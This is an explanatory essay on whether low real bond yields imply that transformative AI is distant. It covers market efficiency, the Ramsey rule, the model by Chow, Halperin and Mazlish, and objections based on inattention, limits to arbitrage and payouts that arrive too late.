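# Do market prices imply that transformative AI is far off?

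## What market prices can and cannot record about the future

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many leading AI researchers expect it within years, but bond prices look like those of an ordinary economy. On 2 December 2026, ten-year US government bonds yielded 2.91% a year after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). That is high by recent standards, but three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, argued in an early 2023 essay that the prospect of transformative AI should push such yields far above the maximum in their historical data, which was below 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI is further off than its forecasters believe or markets are badly wrong. Critics have since disputed this inference, and most of their objections concern what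 a market price measures.

### Transformative AI and AI timelines

The usual definition of transformative AI dates from 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used the term for AI that changes the course of human history at least as profoundly as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because this definition is based on effects, a system could qualify without matching every human ability. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) turned it into two cases for an economic model: aligned AI, which acts in line with human values and makes world output grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI, which causes human extinction.

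The 30% figure comes from the researcher Tom Davidson, who used it to define "explosive growth", about ten times the normal rate. Chow and colleagues treat it as a rough benchmark. At 30% a year, output grows almost fourteenfold in a decade and doubles in just over two and a half years, compared with more than twenty-three years at 3%.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI with a large and sustained impact on living standards, particularly through consumption or existential risk, and sets no numerical threshold for growth. AI that added two or three percentage points to growth for a generation would arguably meet this definition but fall far short of the 30% threshold. A bond yield too low for explosive growth might be compatible with AI of this kind. Most of the debate uses the stricter definition.

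An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, ideally given as a probability distribution. Ajeya Cotra's influential early forecast, made in 2020, had a median of 2050, with a 10% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 20% chance that it would come after 2100. Two years later Cotra moved the median to 2040, and many forecasters have since given much earlier dates. People tend to quote only the median, but asset prices depend on the whole distribution. Someone who bought a ten-year bond in 2020 and accepted Cotra's numbers faced a 10% chance of transformative AI before the bond matured, even though the median date was twenty years after that. The level of AI being forecast also matters, because AI could become able to do most jobs some years before output grew at anything like 30%.

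### The efficient-market hypothesis

Anyone who infers a forecast from a price relies on some version of the efficient-market hypothesis. Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) gave the standard statement, that a market is efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. If they do, nobody can expect to beat the market by trading on that information. In Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, the finance professor John Cochrane explains how competition produces this result. Traders who notice a sign of higher future value that the price doesn't yet reflect will buy, which raises the price until they can no longer profit from it.

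Fama sorted the evidence by the kind of information in question:

- The weak form covers past prices. If it holds, a trader cannot profit from patterns in a price chart.
- The semi-strong form covers everything obviously public, such as company accounts and announcements of share splits.
- The strong form covers all information, including what only insiders know.

The argument from low interest rates needs the semi-strong form of market efficiency, because it assumes only that prices reflect public information about AI, such as benchmark results, research papers and expert forecasts. It would need the strong form if it assumed that bond traders know what an AI company has seen in tests of an unreleased model. In 1970 Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and only limited evidence against the strong form. His 1991 sequel, *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, reported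 clearer signs that corporate insiders hold information that prices do not fully reflect.

Fama never took the hypothesis literally. In his 1970 review he treated it as an "extreme null hypothesis", and in his 1991 review he called the extreme version "surely false" because gathering information and trading on it both cost money. A more sensible version holds that prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on it no longer exceeds the cost. For someone betting on AI over decades, the size of those costs depends on limits to arbitrage, the obstacles that stop informed traders from correcting a wrong price.

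The efficient market hypothesis allows for prices that turn out to be wrong. As Cochrane put it for Chicago Booth, an efficient market "is not supposed to be clairvoyant", so a crash that nobody could have predicted is not evidence against the hypothesis. Similarly, if markets today gave transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving within ten years and it did arrive, 5% might still have been the best estimate from the evidence available today.

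Market efficiency also does not require prices to match expert opinion. Fama allowed for investors to disagree about what a piece of information means, and considered this inefficient only if some investors could consistently make better evaluations than those reflected in market prices. An AI researcher who expects transformative AI sooner than prices imply may therefore be right on this occasion without showing that the market is inefficient. This test is hard to apply to transformative AI, though, because its arrival would happen once and nobody has a record of forecasting it, whereas analysts of company earnings build up a record over hundreds of announcements.

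Market prices do not show when transformative AI will arrive. The yield on a ten-year bond is a single number covering the whole decade, so a small chance of explosive growth starting in year three can have the same effect on it as a larger chance starting in year eight. Comparing bonds of different maturities narrows the possibilities somewhat but does not produce a timeline.

### The joint hypothesis problem

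Suppose a company's shares trade at $150, fifteen times its usual annual profit of $10 a share. It then reports an unexpected profit of $11 a share, and the price rises to $156. That rise is too small if the extra dollar will recur every year, because the shares would then be worth $165 (fifteen times $11), but too large if the extra dollar was a one-off, because they would then be worth about $151. Judging the market's reaction therefore requires a model of what the shares should be worth, and the price movement alone is not enough.

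Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem: any test of market efficiency also tests the model of what the right price would be. Fama considered it a more serious obstacle than trading costs and wrote that "market efficiency per se is not testable". If the data contradict the combination, they don't show which part is wrong. The best-known combination is efficiency and the capital asset pricing model, in which a share's expected return depends only on how strongly the share moves with the market. Researchers found evidence against this combination, but as Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* explains, that evidence could count against the model, the market or both.

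This ambiguity has divided economists for decades. In 1981 Robert Shiller showed that American share prices fluctuated far more than later dividends could justify if investors discounted those dividends at a constant rate. This could mean that investors were irrational or that the discount rate was not constant. Shiller leaned towards the first view and Eugene Fama towards the second, and in 2013 they shared a Nobel prize with Lars Peter Hansen for their work on asset prices. *Empirical Asset Pricing* (Campbell, 2014), a survey of that work, presents it as one coherent research programme despite their disagreement.

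The same problem is severe for AI. Someone who is confident that transformative AI is near and sees low bond yields could conclude either that bonds are mispriced or that the model predicting high yields before transformative AI is wrong. The model cannot be checked against past episodes of 30% growth because there have been none.

Event studies, which test how prices move in a fixed window around a type of news, avoid part of the difficulty. Over a few days, the required return is close to zero under any reasonable model, so errors in the model hardly affect the measurement. Fama thought these studies gave the most direct evidence on efficiency. They can establish that bond yields fell when a company released a new AI system, but explaining why yields fell still requires a model.

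### Bond prices, real yields and TIPS

A bond is a promise of fixed payments. Its yield is the annual return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond until it matures. A bond that costs about $75 now and makes a single payment of $100 in ten years yields 2.9% a year, because $75 growing at that rate for ten years comes to $100. In general, a price of V today for one dollar in h years implies a yield of V^(−1/h) − 1.

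A bond's payments are fixed, so its price and yield move in opposite directions. The *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the American securities regulator, gives the example of a $1,000 ten-year bond that pays 3% a year. If market interest rates fall to 2% after a year, the bond is worth $1,082, because new bonds pay less. If rates rise to 4%, it is worth $925. An investor who correctly foresees higher yields can therefore profit by selling bonds before their prices fall.

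Most bonds are nominal, meaning they promise a number of dollars, whatever those dollars will buy. The real interest rate is the nominal rate minus expected inflation. It is the rate that matters for AI because the argument concerns how much people will be able to consume. Expected inflation is hard to measure, but Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, largely remove the need to estimate it. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* explains that the principal rises and falls with consumer prices, and that the government pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted principal. If someone holds $1,000 of TIPS with a 2% rate and consumer prices rise by 3%, the principal becomes $1,030 and a year's interest goes from $20 to $20.60. Because these adjustments protect the holder's purchasing power, the yield at which TIPS trade is already a real yield.

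On 16 November 2026 the nominal ten-year Treasury yield was 5.12% and the real yield was 2.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Investors receive the difference of 2.2 percentage points for bearing inflation. If inflation averages about that much over the ten years, both bonds will pay the same. Real yields can also be negative, which means that investors accept a sure loss of purchasing power. The annual averages in the St. Louis Fed's *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed* (2026) run from −0.31% in 2021 to 2.45% in 2025.

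TIPS are an imperfect gauge of the real interest rate. Chow and colleagues mention compensation for risk, the difficulty of trading some of these bonds quickly, and quirks in their design. The record is also short, because the US government first auctioned TIPS in January 1997, according to the U.S. Treasury's *History of Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*. The yields therefore cover about thirty years, a period that includes nothing like an industrial revolution.

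### Why a price is not a probability

An extra dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Investors will therefore pay more for an asset that delivers money in hard times than for one that delivers it in good times, even when both are equally likely to pay out. The stochastic discount factor expresses this as the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state of the world.

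Campbell derives the discount factor from imaginary tickets, one for each possible state s, that pay $1 if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. If q(s) is the ticket's price and π(s) is the probability of the state, the discount factor is M(s) = q(s)/π(s), which measures the value of money in that state. Any asset is a bundle of such tickets. If it pays X(s) in state s, its price is the sum over all states of π(s) × M(s) × X(s), so the price depends on probability and the value of money only through their product.

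Suppose there is an 80% chance that the economy grows normally over the next ten years and a 20% chance that AI makes everybody ten times richer than they would be with normal growth. If growth is normal, an inflation-adjusted dollar delivered in ten years is worth 80 cents today. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to wealth, a common assumption, a dollar delivered in the AI boom is worth only 8 cents today. A ticket that pays $1 only if growth is normal therefore costs 0.80 × 0.80, or 64 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 only in the boom costs 0.20 × 0.08, or 1.6 cents. A safe bond that pays $1 either way must cost the same as the two tickets together, 65.6 cents, which is a real yield of 4.3% a year. If normal growth were certain, the bond would cost 80 cents and yield 2.3%.

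So the boom has a one in five chance but accounts for only 2.4% of the bond's price. Reading that share as a probability would understate the boom's chance by a factor of about eight. The effect on the yield also depends heavily on what the unusual state is like. The table shows this for three versions of the state, each with a probability of 20%.

| The unusual state | Value today of a dollar there | Price of the safe bond | Real yield |
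|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody ten times richer | 8 cents | 65.6 cents | 4.3% |
| Human extinction | 0 | 64 cents | 4.6% |
| Everybody half as rich | $1.60 | 96 cents | 0.4% |

Extinction gets a discount factor of zero because nobody would be alive to spend the money, so an asset that paid only after extinction would be worthless however likely extinction was. Andrews and Farboodi point out that a world of unlimited abundance could also have a factor of zero, since one more dollar would make no difference to anyone. Expecting either outcome raises bond yields, so a high yield cannot show whether investors expect the best outcome or the worst. The Ramsey rule, which links the real interest rate to growth and the risk of death, rests on the same intuition. Comparing two assets that pay out on the same date does not help to detect fear of extinction, because extinction adds nothing to either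 price and so does not affect their ratio.

Prices are even harder to interpret when investors disagree. In Campbell's account, each investor's probability for a state, multiplied by the value that investor places on money in that state, must equal the same ticket price. The 1.6-cent ticket fits an investor who gives the boom a 40% chance and values a dollar there at 4 cents, but it also fits one who gives the boom a 10% chance and values the dollar at 16 cents. Trade would tend to produce this result because the investor who thinks a boom is more likely buys more tickets, would be richer in a boom, and so values another dollar there less.

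Opposite expectations can also cancel out in a bond's price. Investors might still see an 80% chance of a normal decade, but also a 10% chance that everybody is ten times richer and a 10% chance that everybody is half as rich. The bond would then cost 80.8 cents and yield 2.2%, almost exactly what it would yield if investors were certain of a normal decade.

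## The argument that low interest rates imply distant transformative AI

Because explosive growth and extinction would both raise bond yields, a low yield counts against both at once. Chow and colleagues built their case on this point in an essay of January 2023, which they later expanded into an academic paper and were still revising in June 2026. In its strongest form the argument has five steps:

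1. Transformative AI would either raise economic growth to 30% a year or more, or cause human extinction.
2. People who expect to be far richer, or expect to be dead, have less reason to save. If investors expected either outcome within the life of a bond, its real yield would be much higher than normal.
3. Real yields on bonds lasting 30 to 50 years are low.
4. Bond investors as a group therefore give transformative AI only a small chance of arriving within that time.
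5. Financial markets are usually good at gathering public information into prices, so their low estimate is evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

Someone who accepts the first four steps and still expects transformative AI soon has to reject the fifth. Chow and colleagues argue that either timelines are long or markets are "radically underestimating" how soon the technology will come. If markets are making that mistake, anyone who sees it could profit by betting that rates will rise. Chow and colleagues lean towards long timelines because they regard market efficiency as a reasonable starting assumption. They present the result as an outside view, an estimate based on general regularities that requires no detailed knowledge of AI, and advise readers to weigh it alongside other models.

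The growth figure in the first step looks less arbitrary beside the historical record. In Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin says growth was roughly 0.3% a year before the industrial revolution and is about 3% today. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30%. Even China's boom, which Halperin calls astounding, averaged about 10% a year over three decades.

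Yields were low when the essay appeared. The 30-year real yield on US government bonds ended 2022 at 1.6% and had averaged 0.7% over the year. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, which reduces the purchasing power of £100 to about £30 by maturity. Austria had a 100-year bond yielding less than 3% before inflation. Someone who expected either explosive growth or extinction before the loan was due would seem to have little reason to lend on such terms.

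### Consumption smoothing and the Ramsey rule

The second step carries most of the weight, and it rests on consumption smoothing, the wish to spread spending over time. Suppose someone can either spend one more unit of consumption today or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r. Spending it today brings extra satisfaction of u′(C₀), where C₀ is today's consumption and u′ is marginal utility, the value of a little more. Lending it brings 1 + r units next year, each worth u′(C₁). The lender discounts that future satisfaction by a factor β, slightly below one, for impatience, and by the probability s of living to enjoy it. A person who has no wish to save more or less must find the two options equally good:

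u′(C₀) = β × s × (1 + r) × u′(C₁)

Economists call this the Euler equation. To get from it to a usable rule, assume that marginal utility falls by about σ per cent whenever consumption rises by 1%, so that u′(C) = C^(−σ). If consumption grows at a rate g, the equation becomes

1 + r = (1 + g)^σ / (β × s)

Taking logarithms of both sides, and measuring r and g as continuously compounded rates, gives the Ramsey rule:

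r = ρ + σg

Here ρ = −ln(β × s), which combines impatience with the risk of death. The parameter σ measures how strongly people want to smooth consumption. Someone with a σ of zero would not care whether a unit of consumption came in a rich year or a poor one. With a σ of 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra unit.

A household that expects to become rich can borrow to spend more now, but a whole economy cannot, because next year's output does not yet exist. If everybody wants to borrow and few want to lend, the market interest rate rises until people are content to consume what the economy produces today.

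Chow and colleagues first apply the rule to a world in which growth is known with certainty. With σ set at 1 and ρ at 0.01, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. At 31%, a bond that pays $100 in ten years would cost less than $7.

The risk of extinction raises the real interest rate through ρ. In their example, a person sees a 50% chance that humanity will die out next year and otherwise expects an unchanged income. At a real interest rate of zero, this person would want to borrow $10, since there is an even chance of never having to repay it. Borrowing stops being attractive only when the rate reaches 100%, at which point the $10 loan costs $20 to repay. A steady 5% annual risk of extinction adds about five percentage points to the rate, about as much as five extra percentage points of growth would add when σ is 1.

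The link between growth and interest rates holds only over long periods. When a central bank raises rates to fight inflation, it slows the economy, so over a year or two high real rates can accompany low growth. That effect fades as prices and wages adjust, so Chow and colleagues look at bonds lasting ten years or more.

In the essay they wrote that "every mainstream economic model" has the property they need. The academic version is more careful. In it they show that the result holds in models where people cannot freely insure against losing their income, and in models where young and old generations overlap. But for growth to raise interest rates, it must make an extra unit of consumption less valuable, and they acknowledge two ways in which that might fail. People might care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, or a stream of new products might keep money as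 useful to the rich as it is to the poor. In either case, growth would no longer raise interest rates, but the risk of extinction still would.

### Why the authors prefer bonds to shares

The stock market may seem a more natural place than interest rates to look for expectations about AI. The undated essay *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* starts with the argument that if superintelligent AI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, investors should be eager to own the leading AI companies, because such a system could create value equal to a large share of world output.

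That reasoning works only for AI that leaves shareholders alive. Hope of aligned AI may push share prices up while fear of unaligned AI pushes them down, so an unremarkable share price could mean that investors expect neither outcome or that they take both seriously. The two expectations cannot cancel out in the bond market, because both would raise interest rates.

Even the effect of growth on share prices is uncertain. If a company's profits grow at a rate g forever and investors discount them at r, its shares are worth this year's profit divided by r − g. Under the Ramsey rule, r − g equals ρ + (σ − 1)g. When σ is 1, growth doesn't affect share prices, because higher profits and a higher discount rate cancel out. When σ is above 1, faster growth lowers share prices. Economists disagree about the value of σ, but interest rates rise with growth as long as σ is positive.

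Wages are less useful than long-term bonds for forecasting AI because they would probably react late. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that AI able to outdo humans at every task would plausibly drive wages down to zero, but only once the technology was more or less available. The price of a 30-year bond responds to what investors expect decades ahead.

### The model with uncertain timelines

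Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so Chow and colleagues also built a model in which it has some probability of arriving each year. They smoothed Cotra's 2022 forecast, which gave 2% a year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052, or about a 63% chance within thirty years. Until AI arrives, the economy grows by 1.8% a year. When it arrives, there is a 15% chance that it is misaligned and humanity dies out, an estimate taken from the philanthropic FTX Future Fund. Otherwise growth jumps to 30% a year. Impatience and σ have the same values as in the certainty case.

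With no prospect of transformative AI, the model gives a real interest rate of 2.8%. With Cotra's probabilities the 30-year rate rises to 5.9%.

The rate rises by only three points, even though certain growth of 30% would take it to 31%, because the price of a thirty-year bond depends mostly on the chance that transformative AI does not arrive at all. A bond that pays a dollar in thirty years costs about 44 cents at a yield of 2.8% and 18 cents at 5.9%. About 16 of those 18 cents come from the 37% chance that transformative AI does not arrive (0.37 × 44). The explosive-growth outcomes add the remaining two cents or so, and extinction adds nothing.

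The same arithmetic explains why the share of misaligned AI makes almost no difference. Raising it from zero to 100% moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because a dollar is nearly worthless after years of explosive growth and entirely worthless after extinction. Timelines matter far more:

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
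| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | about 3 points |
| 50% within ten years | 6.5 points |
| 50% within five years | 13.0 points |

Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were not expecting Cotra's timeline or anything shorter, and were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years. They also tested a more pessimistic scenario, with a 20% chance that the economy would fall into permanent stagnation by 2053, and found that Cotra's timeline would still raise the 30-year rate by 2.1 percentage points.

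The figures for the shortest timelines assume that the yearly probability of transformative AI stays the same after the halfway date, so a 50% chance within five years becomes a 98% chance within thirty, and a 50% chance within ten becomes 88%. Someone might instead give transformative AI a 50% chance within five years but think that, if today's methods fail, it will not come for generations. For this person, a 30-year bond is still worth at least half its ordinary price, so its yield rises by at most about 2.4 points. A ten-year bond would be a better test of that belief, since halving its price adds about seven points to its yield. The ten-year real yield was also 1.6% at the end of 2022, so it showed no sign of this belief either.

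Even without AI, the model overstates interest rates, giving 2.8% when American bonds paid 1.6%. Chow and colleagues blame the model's simplicity. For instance, it leaves out precautionary saving, which would lower the rate. They therefore rely on the difference between the model's rates with and without AI, not on the level of either.

That is a fair way to use a simple model, but it limits what the comparison can establish. If the 30-year yield would have been 0.5% in a world without AI, a yield of 1.6% would be consistent with a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, which adds 1.1 points in the model. Nobody can observe the AI-free rate, so bond prices could reflect a modest probability without anyone being able to identify it. An extra 13 points would be hard to miss, so the argument is much stronger against very short timelines than against moderate ones.

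### Uncertainty, takeoff speed and inequality

Chow and colleagues anticipated several complaints. One is that the Ramsey rule ignores uncertainty about growth. Their model allows for uncertainty about when AI arrives, but growth could also become more erratic from year to year. If it varies around an average of g with variance V, following a lognormal distribution, the rule becomes

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²V

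The last term represents precautionary saving. People fear bad years more than they welcome good ones, so they save against them. The essay says that uncertainty does not change the core logic, but the authors' later paper concedes that a development that raised average growth could still lower interest rates if it made growth risky enough. How much this concession matters depends on whether AI threatens to leave many people poorer. The baseline model excludes that possibility, since everyone who survives in it does at least as well as before.

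The paper treats takeoff speed, the pace at which advanced AI would transform the world once it existed, as a less serious problem. Whether growth accelerates gradually in the years before transformative AI or suddenly afterwards, people who expect high consumption before their bonds mature have less reason to save now. This reasoning holds as long as the takeoff happens before the bonds mature. If investors expected transformative AI in 25 years but didn't expect households to be much richer until a decade after that, those expectations would have little effect on 30-year yields.

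The most serious of these objections is inequality. If only a small group in Silicon Valley expects to become very rich, everyone else may go on saving as before. Chow and colleagues accept that this would dampen the rise in interest rates, but they give two reasons not to overstate the effect. Asset prices roughly reflect investors' views in proportion to their wealth, so a rich minority's saving decisions would have a large influence. They also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone.

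The reason based on wealth fits awkwardly with some of the academic paper's own models, in which people face income risks they cannot insure. In these models the interest rate depends on the "marginal saver", the person who most wants to save. If that person is an employee afraid of losing a job to AI, the wish of AI company shareholders to spend more today need not determine the rate. In the simplest of these models, a person's risk of losing income does not depend on how the economy is doing. Fear of bad luck then lowers the interest rate by a fixed amount, and growth affects the rate just as strongly as in the Ramsey rule. But AI might well change that risk, which would make the relationship more complicated. The paper maintains that growth would still raise rates if everything else stayed the same.

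### How others used the argument

The economist Tyler Cowen brought the essay to a wider readership within weeks. In a Marginal Revolution post, *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023), he called the three authors "favorite thinkers of mine" and quoted their summary at length, without saying whether it was right. Cowen had once proposed as a "third law" that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong. The authors admitted to violating it. They thought the law seems plausible largely because estimates of expected inflation are poor, and they avoided this problem by using inflation-linked bonds.

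Cowen has also predicted, in a column in the Deccan Herald, that AI will raise real interest rates for a considerable time. According to the column, the conventional view is that rates fall as a society becomes wealthier and more productive. Cowen's forecast agrees with the Ramsey rule, but predicting that rates will rise is different from claiming that their current level rules out near-term transformative AI.

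Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) summarised the essay's message two years later: if we believe the markets, artificial general intelligence "is not coming for some time". The post then discussed the objection that economic growth is not a single thing.

Others accept the link between transformative AI and high interest rates but conclude that the market is wrong. Halperin told the Future of Life Institute that the essay grew out of a debate with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later started a hedge fund called Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner has since cited the work approvingly, while expecting interest rates to rise as bond traders start to take AI seriously. The same theory can therefore support either scepticism about short timelines or a bet on them.

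Economists have mostly used the theory without adopting its conclusion about timelines. Andrews and Farboodi draw on it to interpret changes in bond yields as revisions in investors' beliefs, and don't ask whether the level of yields is too low. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, cite it among the reasons AI might raise the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had faded. They also quote a February 2026 speech in which Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, applied similar reasoning to a much milder scenario. Barr expected AI to raise investment, and thought households might save less if they foresaw higher lifetime earnings. Both would raise interest rates, and Barr had already modestly raised his long-run rate estimate because of higher productivity.

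Policymakers disagree, though, about whether AI will raise or lower real interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch contrast Barr with Stephen Miran, then also a Federal Reserve governor, and Kevin Warsh, now its chair. Miran and Warsh argue that AI will expand the economy's capacity and hold down inflation, which would let the central bank keep real rates lower for some time. Their argument is about monetary policy during a productivity boom and does not directly address how 30% growth would affect saving.

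### Halperin's restatement in March 2026

Yields had risen considerably by the time Halperin returned to the argument in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March. He put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range. He thought monetary policy and the fight against inflation probably explained the rise since the pandemic, which he put at around 3.5 points, and that technology companies' borrowing to build data centres was probably pushing rates up as well. This demand for capital is a second way AI can affect interest rates, and it does not require households to save less.

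Halperin still held that markets did not expect change as fast as "people in San Francisco" did, but his claim had become narrower. The 2023 essay had said that investors were not giving high odds to transformative AI even 30 to 50 years ahead. Halperin now limited the claim to the next five or ten years, "maybe even the next 20", and considered a rapid acceleration quite possible in the long run. In the nearer term, he found it entirely plausible that AI would bring a surge in growth like that of the late 1990s, with AI companies making a great deal of money.

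Halperin described the argument as a "simple gut check" that rules out the most extreme scenario over a short period. Growth of 10% or more would raise interest rates a great deal, but the effect of 5% growth, which he said would be astounding, would be hard to detect. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, an expected rise in growth from 2.5% to 5% adds 2.5 points to the real rate, less than the increase since the pandemic that Halperin attributes mostly to other causes. An expected rise to 10% adds 7.5 points, more than twice that increase.

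## The reply that informed investors may not move the price

An accurate forecast of transformative AI affects the bond market only if someone trades on it. That person needs enough capital to move prices and the freedom to use it on this trade. The profit must arrive while money is still worth having, and the trader must survive any losses before then. A critic can therefore accept that interest rates would soar if everybody expected transformative AI, and still doubt that a few well-informed people could push them up.

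### Who looks for the information

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out a paradox in the idea of perfectly informed prices. If prices already reflected all useful information, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would do any, and the information would never reach prices. Fama's more sensible version of efficiency avoids the paradox by allowing prices to be wrong by just enough for investors to recover the cost of their research.

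Much of the evidence about AI is public and almost free to read. Judging what it implies for interest rates decades ahead is expensive, and it is not obvious who would pay for that. A commenter on an appendix by Chow and colleagues pointed out that investors reward analysts for picking shares that go up, but nobody pays them to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%, since all a client could do with the answer is save less.

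But the difference between those two numbers would matter to a bond trader. A ten-year bond is worth about 9% less if the chance of extinction within ten years is 10% rather than 1%, and its fair yield is roughly one percentage point higher. Bond traders compete over basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so an error that large would justify a lot of research, provided other investors eventually came to agree.

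In January 2023, many traders had apparently not considered whether transformative AI was near. One commenter on the original essay, *AGI and the EMH* (artificial general intelligence and the efficient-market hypothesis), argued that traders had not assigned any probability to transformative AI, so prices could not reflect one. Someone who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund confirmed that nobody in that market talked about AI causing a massive rise in growth.

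The essay's authors replied in the same thread that some prominent investors did think about it. The fund manager Cathie Wood expected AGI within 6 to 12 years and thought it could raise growth to 30–50% a year. Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. But both are known for buying technology companies, so it remains unclear whether anyone with such views sets the price of a 30-year bond.

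Inattention is a less convincing explanation today. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, July 2025 version) found that Treasury yields fell by more than 12 basis points on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that some bond investors were paying attention to AI. But a trader can follow AI news closely without considering growth of 30% a year.

### How much a minority can move the price

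If only a few investors expect transformative AI, their effect on prices depends on their share of all wealth. A simple case shows why. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the 30-year real yield rises by three percentage points within five years, and another pays $1 if it does not. Investors for whom σ is 1 will divide their money between the tickets in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. If total wealth is the same in both outcomes, the price of the first ticket is

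q = w₁π₁ + w₂π₂

where w₁ and w₂ are two groups' shares of all wealth and π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities they give to the rise. If investors with 1% of the wealth think the chance is 50% and everyone else thinks it is 2%, the ticket costs 2.48 cents. The minority has raised the price by less than half a cent.

If yields do rise, every dollar the minority spent on those tickets returns about $40, and its share of all wealth goes from 1% to 20%. Its opinion then counts for twenty times as much in the next price. Market prices become more accurate partly in this way, as money moves to people who turn out to be right. This works well for company profits, because new bets settle every quarter. But as another commenter on *AGI and the EMH* observed, a correct forecast of AGI might allow only one or two rounds of profit before the world changed completely. In that case, the people who were right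 would never become rich enough to set the price.

An investor in the same discussion estimated that the capital that backed AGI by the 2030s was probably less than $1 trillion, and argued that a larger pool of people would be willing to trade against even that much money. The authors answered that prices can move without much trading. If news convinces every bondholder that bonds are worth less, they will all accept a lower price at once. This holds for news that nearly everyone interprets the same way, but someone who finds the case for short timelines unpersuasive will treat the lower price as a bargain and buy.

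This dispute affects how much anyone should learn from a low yield. One commenter thought that people who already knew that few others shared their timelines, even among the rich and powerful, should learn nothing more from it. The opposing view was that prices differ from opinion polls because the best-informed traders have the most to gain and so trade the most. That argument is strongest where informed traders have had many chances to win money from everyone else, and they have not yet had many with transformative AI.

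### Trading on a belief and surviving the losses

Many people who work in finance could not make this trade at work. A commenter on *AGI and the EMH* noted that the trading firm Jane Street does not make multi-year bets on interest rates, so an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere. Pension funds do hold bonds for decades, but they have to plan for the pensions they owe in 2045, even if the world might end before then. Banks hold government bonds partly to satisfy regulators. The hedge-fund trader thought that interest-rate markets rarely looked more than one or two years ahead, even for events with widely known dates.

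Short horizons need not matter if each trader expects to sell to another who looks a little further ahead, but *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) argues that they matter a great deal if prices can move the wrong way first. Textbook arbitrage means buying something in one market while selling the same thing for more in another, which should carry no risk. Shleifer and Vishny imagine identical contracts on German government bonds that trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and puts down deposits totalling 6,500 marks. The two prices must eventually meet, but if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000 marks, the trader has to find another 5,000 at once or close the position at a loss.

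The danger grows when informed investors manage clients' money. Shleifer and Vishny built a model of this, which a simple example can illustrate. Suppose an asset is really worth $100, but only specialist traders know it. Other investors are too pessimistic and put in only $70. The specialists invest $20 of their clients' money, which brings the price to $90. Then the other investors become more pessimistic and will put in only $60. As the price falls, the specialists' clients, who cannot tell bad luck from bad judgement, withdraw a dollar for every dollar lost. The specialists lose $4 and their clients withdraw another $4, leaving $12 to add to the other investors' $60, so the price settles at $72. Buying the asset would now earn 39%, compared with 11% at the start, but the specialists have less money to buy it with. Specialists who foresee this danger will invest less to begin with.

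A bet on short AI timelines faces the same problem. Its simplest form is a short sale, in which an investor borrows a bond, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less after yields have risen. How much the price moves depends on the bond's duration, which is roughly the percentage by which the price falls when the yield rises by one point. Suppose the bonds have a duration of 20 years and the investor puts up $25 as security for every $100 sold. If yields fall by about 1.1 points, the bonds become 25% more expensive and the loss uses up the security. Moves of this size can happen within a year. According to Chow and colleagues, the 30-year real yield rose by about two points in 2022.

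Government bonds are among the easiest assets in the world to trade, which Chow and colleagues regard as a reason to trust their prices. Liquidity makes it cheap to open a position, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a wrong price to correct. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, everyone learns the asset's true value in the third and last period, so a specialist who can hold on until then is certain to profit. A fund that trades bonds on its view of AI has no such date to promise its clients, because nobody knows when bond prices will come to reflect that view.

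### The objection that a winning bet pays out too late

Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, argued that an investor who knew that transformative AI was near would do better to spend more now than to tie up capital in a bet, even with plenty of capital and patience. Jakob accepted for the sake of argument that transformative AI would bring either extinction or widely shared explosive growth. In either case, money won by predicting it would be almost useless, because the winner would be dead or so rich that the gain would hardly matter.

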